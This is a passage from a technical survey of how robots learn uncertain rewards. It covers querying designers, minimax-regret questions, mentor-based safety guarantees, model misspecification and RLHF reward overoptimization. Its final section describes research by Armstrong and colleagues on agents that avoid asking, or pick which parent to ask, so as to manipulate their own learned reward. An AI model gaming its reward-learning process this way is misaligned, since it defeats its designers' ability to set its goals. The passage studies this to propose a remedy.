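| 5 | 25% | 1.10 | 0.10 | 4.70 |
| 6 | 30% | 0.68 | −0.32 | 4.38 |
| 7 | 35% | 0.26 | −0.74 | 3.64 |
| 10 | 50% | −1.00 | −2.00 | −1.10 |

The robot should ask about five terrains and take the detour at the other five. If it assumed Alice's error rate stayed at 5%, it would ask about all ten. Following every answer would then leave it 1.10 worse off than asking nothing and taking every detour.

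The stopping point also depends on how much Alice values her time. If she values it at 2 per question, the robot should stop after two questions. Even if she places no value on it, the robot should stop after seven, because her answers do more harm than good once her error rate exceeds about 38%.

To use such a rule, the robot needs an estimate of her error rate, which it could get by occasionally repeating a question, as the study of research papers did. With two options and independent errors, her two answers to a repeated question will match 82% of the time if her error rate is 10%, and about 63% of the time if it is 25%. But the repeats also tire her, and if she remembers her earlier answer, she will look more reliable than she is.

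The order of the questions matters too. Suppose a simple question is worth 3 whenever the robot asks it, while a difficult one is worth 2.8 if Alice is fresh and 0.7 if she has already answered another. A robot that always asks whichever question is worth most at that moment starts with the simple one and gains 3.7 in total, whereas it would gain 5.8 by starting with the difficult one.

Burnat chooses each question by its expected benefit per unit of the designer's time. This helps when some questions take longer than others, but it doesn't account for how one answer affects the next.

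The robot may not know which important questions will come later. If the earlier prompts caused the drop from 17% to 5% in the permission study, then 50 routine questions reduced the chance that a user would stop a dangerous command by about 12 percentage points. Each routine prompt might seem worth a second of the user's time, but together they would have to prevent enough harm to make up for the dangerous commands that a less tired user would have stopped.

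## Combining caution with questions

The robot with the tired designer asked about five kinds of terrain and took the detour at the other five. A robot can also use both responses on the same terrain by taking the detour for now, asking about whatever makes the detour necessary, and changing its plan once the answers allow it. To do this, it needs a way to find a useful question from its cautious plan.

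### Questions that come from the cautious plan

Regan and Boutilier start with a robot that knows only a lower and an upper bound on the reward of each action in each state, with no probabilities over the rewards. The robot computes the minimax-regret plan, and in doing so also finds the reward function under which that plan would lose the most, called the witness. The witness shows what the robot may be giving up by being cautious.

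The robot then asks whether one of the uncertain rewards is at least the midpoint between its bounds, so either answer halves the interval. People find it hard to attach exact numbers to rewards, so Regan and Boutilier suggest turning the question into a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble.

Suppose the detour is worth 6, as before, and the robot knows only that crossing is worth between −20 and 10. The true value is 8, so Alice answers yes to each of the questions below.

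| Alice's latest answer | Crossing is worth | Largest regret of detour | Largest regret of crossing | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | −20 to 10 | 4 | 26 | Detour |
| At least −5 | −5 to 10 | 4 | 11 | Detour |
| At least 2.5 | 2.5 to 10 | 4 | 3.5 | Cross |
| At least 6.25 | 6.25 to 10 | 4 | 0 | Cross |

The last answer proves that crossing is the best plan, even though the robot still doesn't know the exact reward for crossing. If Alice had answered no to the first question, the robot could have stopped asking, because a crossing worth less than −5 is certainly worse than the detour.

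The robot can also use the largest regret to decide when to stop asking. This regret is 4 at the start, so all further answers together are worth at most 4 per crossing. The robot can calculate this limit without relying on a prior.

### Two ways to pick the reward to ask about

Regan and Boutilier compare two strategies. With "halve largest gap", the robot asks about the reward with the widest interval. With "current solution", it multiplies the width of each interval by how often its plan would use that reward, does the same for the best plan under the witness, and asks about the reward with the largest product.

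Suppose there is also a gravel yard that none of the routes passes through, with a reward between −50 and 50. Under "halve largest gap", the robot asks two questions about the gravel before it asks about the crossing. Under "current solution", the gravel scores zero because neither plan goes there, so the robot asks about the crossing immediately.

The robot finds that question only because it considers the witness's plan as well as its own, which is the detour that avoids the uncertain terrain. Regan and Boutilier also tried "current solution" with a worst-case planner, but weighted the intervals only by the worst-case plan's visits. In this example, such a robot would take the detour and, already knowing everything about it, would have no reason to ask about the crossing.

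They tested both planners with both strategies on 20 randomly generated tasks, each with 50 unknown rewards and a simulated designer who always answered correctly. Minimax regret with "current solution" did best. It found a nearly optimal plan in fewer than 50 questions on average, and the largest possible regret reached zero in fewer than 100. Many of the questions therefore served to prove that a plan it had already found was good. Except very early on, this combination even guaranteed a higher minimum reward than the worst-case planners.

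The robot achieved this while learning relatively little about the reward function. At the end, the intervals still had 67.8% of their original total width. With "halve largest gap", only 15.6% remained, but regret fell more slowly. As with the question about gravel and sand, a large reduction in uncertainty was less useful than a small one in the right place.

A larger test involved dividing computing resources between two servers as demand changed. It had 900 rewards, and a server would have had to run its own simulations to produce each answer. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered about 12% of the rewards. The worst-case planner with "current solution" asked about 68% of them.

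The guarantee holds only if the answers are correct. If Alice wrongly believes that harmful terrain is harmless, she will answer yes all three times, and the robot will cross with a calculated maximum regret of zero and an actual regret of 26. Regan and Boutilier leave mistaken answers to future work. Their exact calculation is also feasible only for small problems. The faster approximation, which they used for the servers, can underestimate the maximum regret, so a robot that relies on it may stop asking too early. In their tests, the approximation's error was well under 10% on average.

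### Asking permission for side effects

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, use a stricter form of caution. Their robot has to turn off a switch in another room. The quickest route would dirty a carpet, and the alternatives involve opening a door and possibly moving boxes that may contain something fragile. The user knows which changes are acceptable but hasn't told the robot, so it treats every change she hasn't mentioned as forbidden and asks for permission when a change would help.

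To avoid tedious questions, the robot works out which permissions could matter. It first plans as if everything were allowed and finds the route over the carpet. Then it plans as if the carpet were off limits and finds a route that moves a box and opens a door. It keeps forbidding the things its routes would change until it finds no new routes. In this example, four features are worth asking about. The robot has no reason to ask about another box and another door, because it wouldn't change them even with permission.

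Zhang and colleagues then assume that the robot may interrupt the user only once, to ask about a limited number of features. It chooses the question by minimax regret, where regret is now how much more reward it could have obtained by asking a different question of the same size. Suppose the robot may ask about one feature. The long way round changes nothing and is worth 2, the carpet route is worth 10, and a route that requires moving one box is worth 7.

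| Question | Worst case for this question | Reward after asking it | Reward after the other question | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May I cross the carpet? | Only the box may change | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| May I move the box? | Only the carpet may change | 2 | 10 | 8 |

The robot asks about the carpet. Adding a route worth 9 that required permission for both another box and a door would not change this choice, because no single permission would make that route available.

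This method needs no probabilities, which helps when the robot has no good prior, but it can waste the one question. If the user almost certainly objects to dirt on her carpet and almost certainly doesn't mind about the box, the robot will still ask about the carpet. If the chance of permission is 1%, asking about the carpet adds 0.08 to the expected reward, whereas asking about the box would add nearly 5.

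The robot can also have no permitted route at all. Staying where it is would be perfectly cautious, but would leave the switch on. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) have the robot ask about one feature at a time until it has a permitted route or can prove that none exists. The robot now has a probability that each feature is free to change, and it tries to ask as few questions as possible on average.

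In one example, the first route changes features A and B and the second changes A and C. The user allows a change to A with probability 0.5, and to B or C with probability 0.6 each. Asking about A first takes 1.7 questions on average, even though A is the feature the user is most likely to protect. Both routes need permission to change A, so a refusal rules out both and ends the questioning. A more obvious approach is to choose the route most likely to be allowed and ask about the feature on it that the user is most likely to let the robot change. That means starting with B or C, which takes 2.24 questions on average.

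Zhang and colleagues turn this idea into a general rule. To show that the task is possible, the robot needs permission for at least one feature in every set that could block all the routes, and to show that it is impossible, it needs a refusal for at least one feature on every route. A good question makes progress towards both. In their tests, a method based on this rule found nearly optimal questions with much less computation than an exhaustive search.

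In both papers, the robot stays within its permissions, and each answer can only add to what it is allowed to do. This holds only if the user answers correctly and the list of features includes everything she cares about.

### Asking where the learned plan could fail

A ban on unapproved changes works when the robot can list the changes. A robot that learns from demonstrations is often a little uncertain about almost everything, so it has to judge where being wrong would lose the most reward. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) uses that judgment to choose what the robot asks.

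Their robot draws possible rewards from its posterior and plans with the most probable one. For each state, it calculates how much this plan would lose under each sampled reward, compared with the best plan for that reward. It then takes the value at risk, the loss that the plan exceeds in only, say, 5% of the samples. The robot asks the demonstrator what to do in the state where the value at risk is highest, updates its posterior and repeats. It stops when the value at risk is below a chosen threshold in every state. The designer can set this threshold as a percentage, such as a loss of at most 5% of the best possible reward, which is easier to choose than a raw number.

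Whether the robot asks can depend on the risk measure. Suppose there is a 4% probability that crossing is harmful, with a loss of 26, and that it otherwise loses nothing. The 95% value at risk of crossing is then zero, so the robot does not ask. If the probability is 6%, the value at risk is 26 and the robot asks. With conditional value at risk, which averages the worst 5% of losses, the robot would ask in both cases, because the measure is about 21 even in the first.

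In small grid worlds with 48 features, risk-based questions reduced the learned plan's loss faster than questions about where the robot was least sure which action was right. An example from Brown and colleagues suggests why. Their robot was unsure what to do near some blue cells, but every path from there crossed blue, so learning more about blue could not improve the plan. With the method based on uncertainty about actions, the robot still asked about the blue cells, while with the risk-based method it moved on to asking about yellow cells that it could avoid.

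The risk-based method did not always need the fewest questions. When the demonstrator marked the good and bad parts of a path that the robot proposed, a method based on information gain reduced the loss more per question. But that method took over 14 minutes to choose each question, compared with a hundredth of a second for the risk-based method. The difference in time probably matters more than a few extra answers to a demonstrator who has to wait in front of the robot.

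The method also helps more when informative states are rare. In the grid worlds where features and rewards were everywhere, random questions did nearly as well. In a world where only a few states mattered, random questions required 3.45 times as many demonstrations to bring the worst loss close to zero.

Brown and colleagues also had a robot learn where to place a vase or a spoon on a cluttered table. Before each question, the robot generated 50 arrangements of the table and asked about the one with the highest value at risk. In simulation, its estimate of the risk stayed above the largest error it made and got closer to that error as it received more demonstrations. This is encouraging for the stopping rule, since a robot that underestimated its errors would stop too soon. However, the answers came from a simulated demonstrator whose reward fitted the robot's model.

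The robot in this method judges risk to choose questions and decide when to stop asking them, but it doesn't act cautiously, because the plan it evaluates is still its best guess. The stopping rule is therefore most useful as a test before deployment. A robot that has to work before it passes that test also needs a cautious planner.

### Playing safe until the answers arrive

Liampas combines a cautious planner with the questions used in active inverse reward design, in which the designer picks the best of several reward functions. While in use, the robot stores the environments it encounters until it has a batch. It then chooses one set of reward functions that should be informative across the whole batch and asks the designer which of them works best in each environment. It updates its posterior after every answer and uses the updated posterior for the next batch. Meanwhile, it plans cautiously,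 using either the lowest sampled reward for each cell or a penalty on variance.

This addresses the limitation that Mindermann and colleagues acknowledged. If the robot encounters lava during use, lava enters the next batch, and a question about that batch can reveal lava's weight in the reward function. The cautious planner protects the robot from when it first sees lava until the designer answers.

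Liampas tested the system on 12 by 12 grid worlds with a simulated designer. The designer answers each question once per environment, so counting questions underestimates her work.

| Setting | Questions needed | Environments per question | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training environment | About 50, for near-optimal behaviour | 1 | About 50 |
| 4 batches of 5, up to 5 questions each | 6 | 5 | 30 |
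| 11 batches of 5, 1 question each | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 4 batches of 10, up to 3 questions each | 1 | 10 | 10 |

The robot identified the true reward exactly when Liampas used batches of environments, but only came close with a single environment, even though he chose the questions in the same way. New environments helped more than new questions about old ones, which fits what He and Dragan found when their robot chose the environments. Liampas also tried asking for one answer per batch, which would have saved the designer a lot of work, but the posterior never converged on a single reward.

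A larger batch makes each question more informative but keeps the robot cautious for longer. The detours it takes while the batch fills lose as much reward as detours taken while waiting for a slow reply. That loss may be acceptable if a question seriously interrupts the designer. Otherwise, the robot should ask sooner about terrain it encounters repeatedly.

In another experiment, Liampas introduced new features with each of six batches, to imitate a robot that keeps encountering the unexpected. The robot reached optimal performance after about 40 answers, only slightly more than when every feature was present from the start. This is surprisingly good because, at ten answers per batch, the robot had completed only four batches and should not yet have encountered the features reserved for the last two. Either those features mattered little in the test environments or the experiment differed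 from its description, so the result is weak evidence that the robot can learn about hazards as they arise.

While the robot was still very uncertain in this experiment, the cautious planner roughly halved the variance of its reward. But Liampas designed his cautious planners to keep this variance low, so the reduction mainly shows that the planner worked as designed. He doesn't report how often either planner did something seriously harmful, which would be a better measure of what caution achieved. The study also has one author, its designer answers according to the robot's own model, and nobody appears to have repeated it with people.

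The two parts of the system also work separately. The robot chooses its questions by information gain, without considering how much its caution hurts its performance. If it used the witness from Regan and Boutilier, it could instead ask first about the terrain that forces it into the longest detours.

### Help as a safe option

A robot can also treat asking as one of its available actions and decide whether to ask the same way it decides where to drive. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) tested whether a robot would learn to choose such an action without being programmed to recognise danger.

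Their learner sees images of handwritten digits and earns 1 for naming the digit correctly and 0 otherwise. It can also choose an eleventh action, "ask for help", which always earns 0.25. After training, it sees pictures of clothing or letters. A learner that used a single neural network to predict the rewards and picked the action with the highest prediction asked for help with fewer than 2% of the clothing images. For the rest, it named the digit that the shoe or shirt most resembled.

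Mohammedalamen and colleagues instead trained 2,000 networks on the same digits from different random starting points. The networks' predictions agree for digits and for help, which earns 0.25, but differ on the reward for assigning each label to a shoe. The spread of predictions serves as an approximate posterior over rewards.

The learner plans with the k-of-N rule. It samples $N$ reward functions, keeps the $k$ under which its current plan does worst, improves the plan against those, and repeats with new samples. With $k = N$, this is planning with the mean reward function. With $k = 1$ and a large $N$, it approaches worst-case planning. In between, it approximates the conditional value at risk for the worst $k/N$ of cases.

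In the detour example with a 5% probability of harm, the rule values the crossing as follows. The detour is always worth 6.

| Rule | Value of crossing | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10-of-10 | 8.5 | Cross |
| 5-of-10 | 7.0 | Cross |
| 1-of-10 | −2.0 | Detour |
| 1-of-20 | −9.2 | Detour |

The sampling that made worst-case planning erratic earlier does less damage here, because the learner averages over many draws instead of relying on one.

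With the 1-of-20 rule, the learner asked for help with 89% of the clothing images and 68% of the letters when it planned for one image at a time. It asked about only 2% of unfamiliar examples of digits, which it labelled almost perfectly. The letters it guessed at usually looked like digits, such as an "o" or an "l".

When the learner had to plan for all the clothing images together, it asked for help with only 29% of them, because a single bad reward function had to apply to the whole collection and few networks predicted low rewards for every guess. The trajectory-wide rule in Lavaland had the same weakness.

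The learners also needed enough data to become cautious. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues added noise to the rewards and trained the networks on only 1% of the digits, stricter rules no longer led to more requests for help, because the networks had not learned that asking reliably earned a small reward. A robot that has rarely asked for help may therefore be as uncertain about asking as about everything else. In another test, asking for help was good when a signal showed that help was available and bad otherwise. The cautious learners asked often when the signal showed that help was available and never when it did not.

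In all these tasks, though, the help action returns a fixed reward and no answer. The learner could ask about the same shoe forever and never find out what it is. The help action is therefore a detour in the sense used so far. The experiments show that a robot can learn when to hedge, but not that it can learn when information is worth having.

### Planning around the answer

An assistance agent treats the person as part of the environment in which it plans. It can anticipate her answers, which are observations that help reveal the hidden reward. It can choose what to ask and when, and do useful work in the meantime, so it doesn't need one stage for learning the reward and another for acting on it.

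Suppose the robot has to travel some distance to reach the fork between the detour and the crossing, and there is a 60% chance that the crossing is closed for repairs. A perfect answer is worth 3.8 if the crossing is open and nothing if it is closed, and asking a question lowers the reward by 1. If the robot asks before leaving, it gains 0.4 × 3.8 − 1 = 0.52 on average. If it waits until it reaches the fork and asks only if the crossing is open, it gains 0.4 × (3.8 − 1) = 1.12 on average.

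The journey to the fork is the same under every candidate reward, so the robot loses nothing by starting before it has an answer. But Alice may be unavailable later, so waiting to ask is better only if the chance of reaching her at the fork is above about 60%, assuming the robot incurs the penalty for asking whenever the crossing is open. An agent that plans this way also takes into account that it can still use the detour if she doesn't reply, so it can wait longer than one with no safe alternative.

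This is the most complete way of combining the two responses, since the same calculation covers the detour, the question and the delay. It is also the hardest to compute, because the agent has to plan for every answer it might hear as well as every action it might take. The agent can behave sensibly only if it has a good model of how the person will answer.

### Guarantees when a mistake is permanent

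The methods so far choose good questions but don't guarantee that a robot will avoid disaster while it learns. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove such a guarantee for a robot that can consult a mentor. At each step, the robot sees its situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what she would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm. The robot's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these probabilities over all $T$ steps.

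Regret here is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the robot's. The aim is for both regret and the share of steps on which the robot asks to approach zero as $T$ grows. The robot never observes the probabilities, so it learns only from what the mentor shows it.

This is impossible without further assumptions. Plaut and colleagues divide the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so that an answer in one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose a robot makes a million decisions spread evenly over 10,000 sections and asks so rarely that it has no answer for nearly all of them. It guesses wrong half the time, and the numbers can be chosen so that each wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. After 500,000 such mistakes, its chance of survival is about 1 in 270,000, whereas a mentor who knew the correct action in every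 section would be perfectly safe.

Their positive result needs two main assumptions. One is that knowledge carries over between similar situations, which they call local generalization. If $m(x)$ is the mentor's action in situation $x$ and $\mu(x, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ avoids catastrophe there, then for any other situation $x'$

$$|\mu(x, m(x)) - \mu(x, m(x'))| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

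One assumption is that copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is almost as safe as doing what she would do now, and that the possible loss grows at most in proportion to the distance between the two situations. The other is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. The example in this section breaks the second assumption, because the number of independent rules grows without limit.

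The robot keeps a weight for each policy the mentor might be following, and occasionally asks the mentor at random to update the weights. The standard learning algorithm for this is called Hedge, which is unrelated to hedging as defined here. At each step, the robot draws a policy according to the weights. If the mentor has taken that policy's action in a sufficiently similar situation, the robot takes it too, and otherwise it asks the mentor.

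The random questions keep the number of mistakes low, and the similarity check keeps each mistake from being very dangerous. Together they bring the total risk from mistakes towards zero. The robot doesn't need a prior over rewards or a model of the consequences of its actions.

### What the guarantees assume

The rates are slow. If situations have $n$ features, the bound on how often the robot asks shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. Reducing the bound tenfold takes a million times as many steps with one feature, and $10^{42}$ times as many with ten. These are worst-case bounds, so a real robot could do much better, but they don't guarantee that questions will become rare within the designer's lifetime.

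The guarantee is also relative to the mentor. If she would eventually cause a catastrophe, the robot may cause one too and still have zero regret. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes systems should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if nobody can fill that role, it may be better not to build the system. The mentor must also answer before the robot has to act, which a surgeon supervising an operating robot can do but a designer who reads her messages in the evening cannot.

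A robot with a job to do must do more than avoid catastrophe, which it could manage by doing nothing if its mentor does nothing. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the result to reward in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. Some of their robot's decisions are irreversible, nobody resets it after a mistake, and it may never see exactly the same state twice.

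A robot may have to choose between two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. If it can only learn which is which by trying one, it will choose wrong half the time and can never recover. Much of learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that every mistake is reversible, or by judging the robot only on how well it does after the mistake, a standard by which a robot trapped in the low-reward state performs perfectly.

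Plaut and colleagues compare the robot's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an early disaster counts at every later step. They prove that the robot's average shortfall per step and its rate of asking can both approach zero. Unexpectedly, the proof also shows that any method guaranteed to avoid catastrophe across all the problems they consider earns nearly as much as the mentor in these environments. This doesn't mean that avoiding catastrophe in one particular environment is enough to earn a high reward there.

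According to the 2025 paper, earlier guarantees of this kind covered only environments with a finite number of states, where a robot with enough time can ask about every one. The new result removes that limit but still assumes that knowledge carries over between similar states. Its bound on the average shortfall also weakens quickly as the number of features grows. With $n$ features, the bound falls in proportion to $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$ over $T$ steps, so a tenfold improvement with ten features takes $10^{22}$ times as many steps.

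In an unfamiliar situation, these robots always ask instead of taking a detour, because asking is the only option proven safe. Asking at the first sight of lava is the right policy for a robot with a mentor at its side. But a robot that may have to wait for its mentor's answer also needs something safe to do in the meantime, and none of the guarantees cover the wait.

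## When neither caution nor questions help

Hedging and asking both depend on a reward posterior that is roughly right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not expect inverse reward design to work well unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. Otherwise the robot may guard against the wrong dangers, and another answer from the designer may only make it more confident in a wrong reward function.

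### When no weights fit the designer's wishes

Their example is a version of Lavaland in which the robot sees each terrain only as red, green and blue values. A linear reward then has one weight per colour, and probably no set of weights expresses what Alice wants.

As a simpler case, suppose each cell has a red value and a green value, each either 0 or 1, and its reward is a constant plus a weight for each colour present.

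| Terrain | Red | Green | What Alice wants | Weights learned without lava | Closest fit to all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asphalt | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −3.75 |
| Sand | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −3.75 |
| Grass | 0 | 1 | −3 | −3 | −0.25 |
| Lava | 1 | 0 | −10 | +1 | −7.25 |

Whatever the weights are, the rewards for asphalt and sand must add up to the same total as the rewards for grass and lava, because each pair contains one red value and one green value. Alice wants a total of −2 for one pair and −13 for the other, so no weights can produce the rewards she wants.

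If the robot has correctly learned the rewards for asphalt, sand and grass in training, only one set of weights remains possible, and it makes lava worth +1. Even a worst-case planner then has no reason to avoid the lava and drives into it. A robot that chooses questions by information gain won't ask about lava either, because it is already certain of the weights.

Suppose Alice notices the problem and tells the robot that lava is worth −10. If the robot picks the weights with the smallest total squared error across the four terrains, it gets the values in the last column. It now avoids lava but prefers grass to asphalt, so it will cross lawns. Alice's answer was correct, but it made the robot misrank grass and asphalt, which it had previously ranked correctly. Mindermann and colleagues found a similar confident error when their robot assumed a linear reward and the true one was quadratic.

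### When the features miss something

In the colour example, the robot can at least tell lava from everything else. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that carries a cup but has no feature for the cup's distance from the table. A person who wants the cup lower pushes the arm down. The robot can explain the push only by the features it has, so it may draw a wrong conclusion about one of them.

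When a feature is missing from every candidate reward function, two paths that differ only in that feature earn the same reward under each candidate. Neither path looks riskier, so caution doesn't help, and the robot expects to learn nothing by asking the person to choose between them.

A question about something else can even do harm. Suppose a fifth of all sandy patches are quicksand, which the robot's sensors can't distinguish from firm sand. Crossing is worth 10 on firm sand and −20 on quicksand, and a detour is worth 6. A robot that knows nothing about sand takes the detour. It then asks Alice, who looks at a map of firm sand and truthfully says the sand is safe. The robot now crosses every patch and earns an average of 4, instead of the 6 it would get from the detour.

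### When the robot overrates the designer

The robot's model of the designer can also be wrong. In particular, $\beta$, the number that measures how reliably she picks the better option, may be too high. According to Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, earlier work often set it to 1 or another fixed value, whatever kind of feedback people gave. They prove that if a person makes a suboptimal choice $c$, the likelihood of the true reward $r^*$ falls exponentially as the assumed value $\hat\beta$ rises:

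$$P(c \mid r^*, \hat\beta) \le e^{-\hat\beta \Delta}$$

where $\Delta$ is the true reward the person gave up by not choosing the best option.

Suppose unfamiliar terrain has a 20% chance of being harmful. Crossing is again worth 10 if the terrain is safe and −20 if it is harmful, or 4 on average. The detour is worth 6, so without an answer the robot takes the detour. It asks Alice to choose between a reward function that favors crossing and one that favors the detour. The terrain is harmful, but she picks the one that favors crossing. Her real $\beta$ is 0.02, so she makes this mistake 37% of the time.

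| Assumed $\beta$ | Probability of harm after her answer | Expected reward of crossing | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (correct) | 15% | 5.4 | Detour |
| 0.05 | 9% | 7.3 | Cross |
| 0.2 | 0.2% | 9.9 | Cross |
| 1 | About $10^{-12}$ | 10.0 | Cross |

With an assumed $\beta$ of 1, a worst-case planner that draws 100 samples from the posterior also crosses, because her answer has made harmful candidates so unlikely that the planner will almost never draw one.

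This robot expects to average 9.1 by asking, over both kinds of terrain and both answers, but it averages 5.7, less than the 6 it would have earned by never asking. Good's argument doesn't rule this out, because the gain it establishes is an expected one, calculated with the robot's own probabilities.

Asking more questions doesn't help. Suppose the terrain is harmful and Alice answers ten times, with independent errors, and is right six times. A robot with the correct $\beta$ puts the probability of harm at 25% and takes the detour. A robot that assumes a $\beta$ of 1 is certain that the terrain is harmless. It believes Alice would almost never favor crossing harmful terrain by mistake, because that loses 26. An unnecessary detour loses only 4, so the robot considers that mistake much more likely and lets one wrong answer outweigh six right ones.

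This robot overestimates $\beta$ by a factor of 50. *MAVRL* (2026), which learns rewards from several kinds of feedback, includes a stress test in which the model overestimates $\beta$ by a factor of 500.

In simulated grid worlds, Ghosal and colleagues found that a default $\beta$ of 1 led to much higher regret than a fitted value when people's choices were very noisy. Setting $\beta$ too low did much less damage than setting it too high, so they recommend choosing a lower value when unsure. If the person never makes mistakes, the true reward still fits her choices at least as well as any other, however low the assumed $\beta$. But a lower $\beta$ makes the robot learn less from each answer, so it will probably need more of them.

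To estimate $\beta$, the researchers asked people to give feedback for a reward that the robot already knew. In a study with seven users, using this estimate improved learning from demonstrations, which were hard to give because the controls were slippery, and did not harm learning from comparisons. The estimate helped most when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request, because $\beta$ affects both that choice and how the robot interprets the reply.

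A single number can't describe every systematic error, though. Fitting $\beta$ helped when the simulated people were short-sighted, but not when they overestimated the chance of good outcomes.

### When the designer overlooked an option

A person's choice shows what she prefers only among the options she considered, and the robot has to guess what those were. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because she didn't notice a cheaper packet. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging and higher prices. It could misread Alice's proxy in the same way, by assuming she rejected a reward she never thought of.

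In the simulations, a wrong guess about the alternatives usually didn't change the robot's plan. The serious failures came when the person had overlooked the best option and had also considered options missing from the robot's list. The average loss was then 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the list contained everything the person had considered. The largest loss was 24.7.

In one such case, the person chooses the less bad of two long routes through lava. The robot wrongly believes that all her alternatives were shorter and crossed less lava, so it concludes that she wants long routes and lava, the opposite of the truth. Playing safe would then offer little protection, because the rewards that penalize lava have lost most of their probability in the robot's posterior.

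Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many alternatives rather than too few. This reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. In another test, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed she had also rejected a route that avoided both the goal and the lava. The robot still learned a poor reward.

### Good questions for the wrong model

A robot that chooses its own questions relies on its model twice, as Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, point out for active learning in general. It uses the model to decide what to ask and again to interpret the answer. They divide a learner's average squared error into

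$$\mathbb{E}[(\bar f - f^*)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(\hat f - \bar f)^2] + 2\,\mathbb{E}[(\bar f - f^*)(\hat f - \bar f)]$$

where $f^*$ is the truth, $\bar f$ is the best approximation the model allows and $\hat f$ is what the learner has learned. No question can reduce the error of $\bar f$ itself. The last term is positive if the learner's own errors tend to point in the same direction as the model's, and negative if the two tend to cancel.

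Information gain doesn't account for this interaction, or for whether the questions resemble the situations the learner will face later. When Tang and colleagues also considered both in choosing questions, their method did better than information gain alone. They study prediction rather than reward learning, but their result is a reason to be careful when searching for revealing environments. If no weights fit all four terrains, a robot that asks mostly about rare lava maps may learn to avoid lava but behave worse on ordinary lawns.

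Errors in a learned reward matter more once a system starts to optimise it. Developers often train language models by collecting people's judgments of responses, fitting a reward model to those judgments and then training the language model to score well on it. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual pattern, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the score from a separate model that stands in for the true reward rises and then falls.

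The reward model may fit people's judgments well and still be unreliable for the responses that training seeks out, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes the learned reward as a mixture

$$r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)s$$

of true acceptability $q$ and a spurious feature $s$, such as length. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.6, and a short response has $q = 0.9$ and $s = 0$, while a long one has $q = 0.6$ and $s = 1$. The short response earns 0.54 and the long one 0.76, so training favors the worse response.

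### The incentive not to ask

A robot may also have a reason to avoid a question. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward while they act on it. In its main example, an agent in a small grid asks its parents whether to become a banker or a doctor. Under the banker reward, reaching some money to the north earns 10. Under the doctor reward, reaching a stethoscope to the south earns 1. Both rewards subtract 0.1 each turn. The agent gives the two rewards equal weight until it asks a parent, and it adopts the reward named by the first parent it asks.

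Suppose the agent already knows that both parents would say "doctor".

| Plan | Agent's own count | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the money | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| Ask the father, then fetch the stethoscope | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Go straight to the stethoscope | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The agent goes to the money without asking. It values a plan $\pi$ by

$$V(\pi) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R(h)$$

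where $h$ is the full history of what it does and sees, and $R$ is a possible reward. The plan affects what happens, but it also affects which reward the agent uses to score what happens. As long as the agent doesn't ask, half of the banker reward still counts.

An agent that updated on everything it knew could predict the answer, so it would already have adopted the doctor reward. Most of the robots described so far avoid this problem because they treat the true reward as fixed and the designer's answers as evidence about it.

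The agent can also ask a question it doesn't need and, in effect, choose its own reward by choosing whom to ask. If it knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", it walks to the mother and then back to the money, which earns 9.5 instead of the 9.9 for going straight to the money.

Armstrong and colleagues propose a learning process that the agent cannot influence. The reward has to depend only on facts about the environment $\mu$, which the agent can discover but not change:

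$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

An agent can have a reason to manipulate its reward function even if doing so leaves the expected reward function unchanged. Suppose a coin flip decides whether a chess-playing agent plays white or black, and the agent earns its reward if the colour it plays wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the rewards so that it earns its reward if the other colour wins. Either way, there is a 50% chance that the reward is for a white win. But the agent makes the swap, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

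Armstrong and colleagues make a process immune to influence by defining the correct reward through a hypothetical. An agent told to maximise whatever reward an envelope contains an hour from now could write the reward itself. It would gain nothing by doing so if it had to maximise the reward the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched the agent on. In the grid, they define the correct reward as the one the mother would name if the agent went straight to her. An agent that knows she would say "doctor" then goes directly to the stethoscope and earns 0.9.

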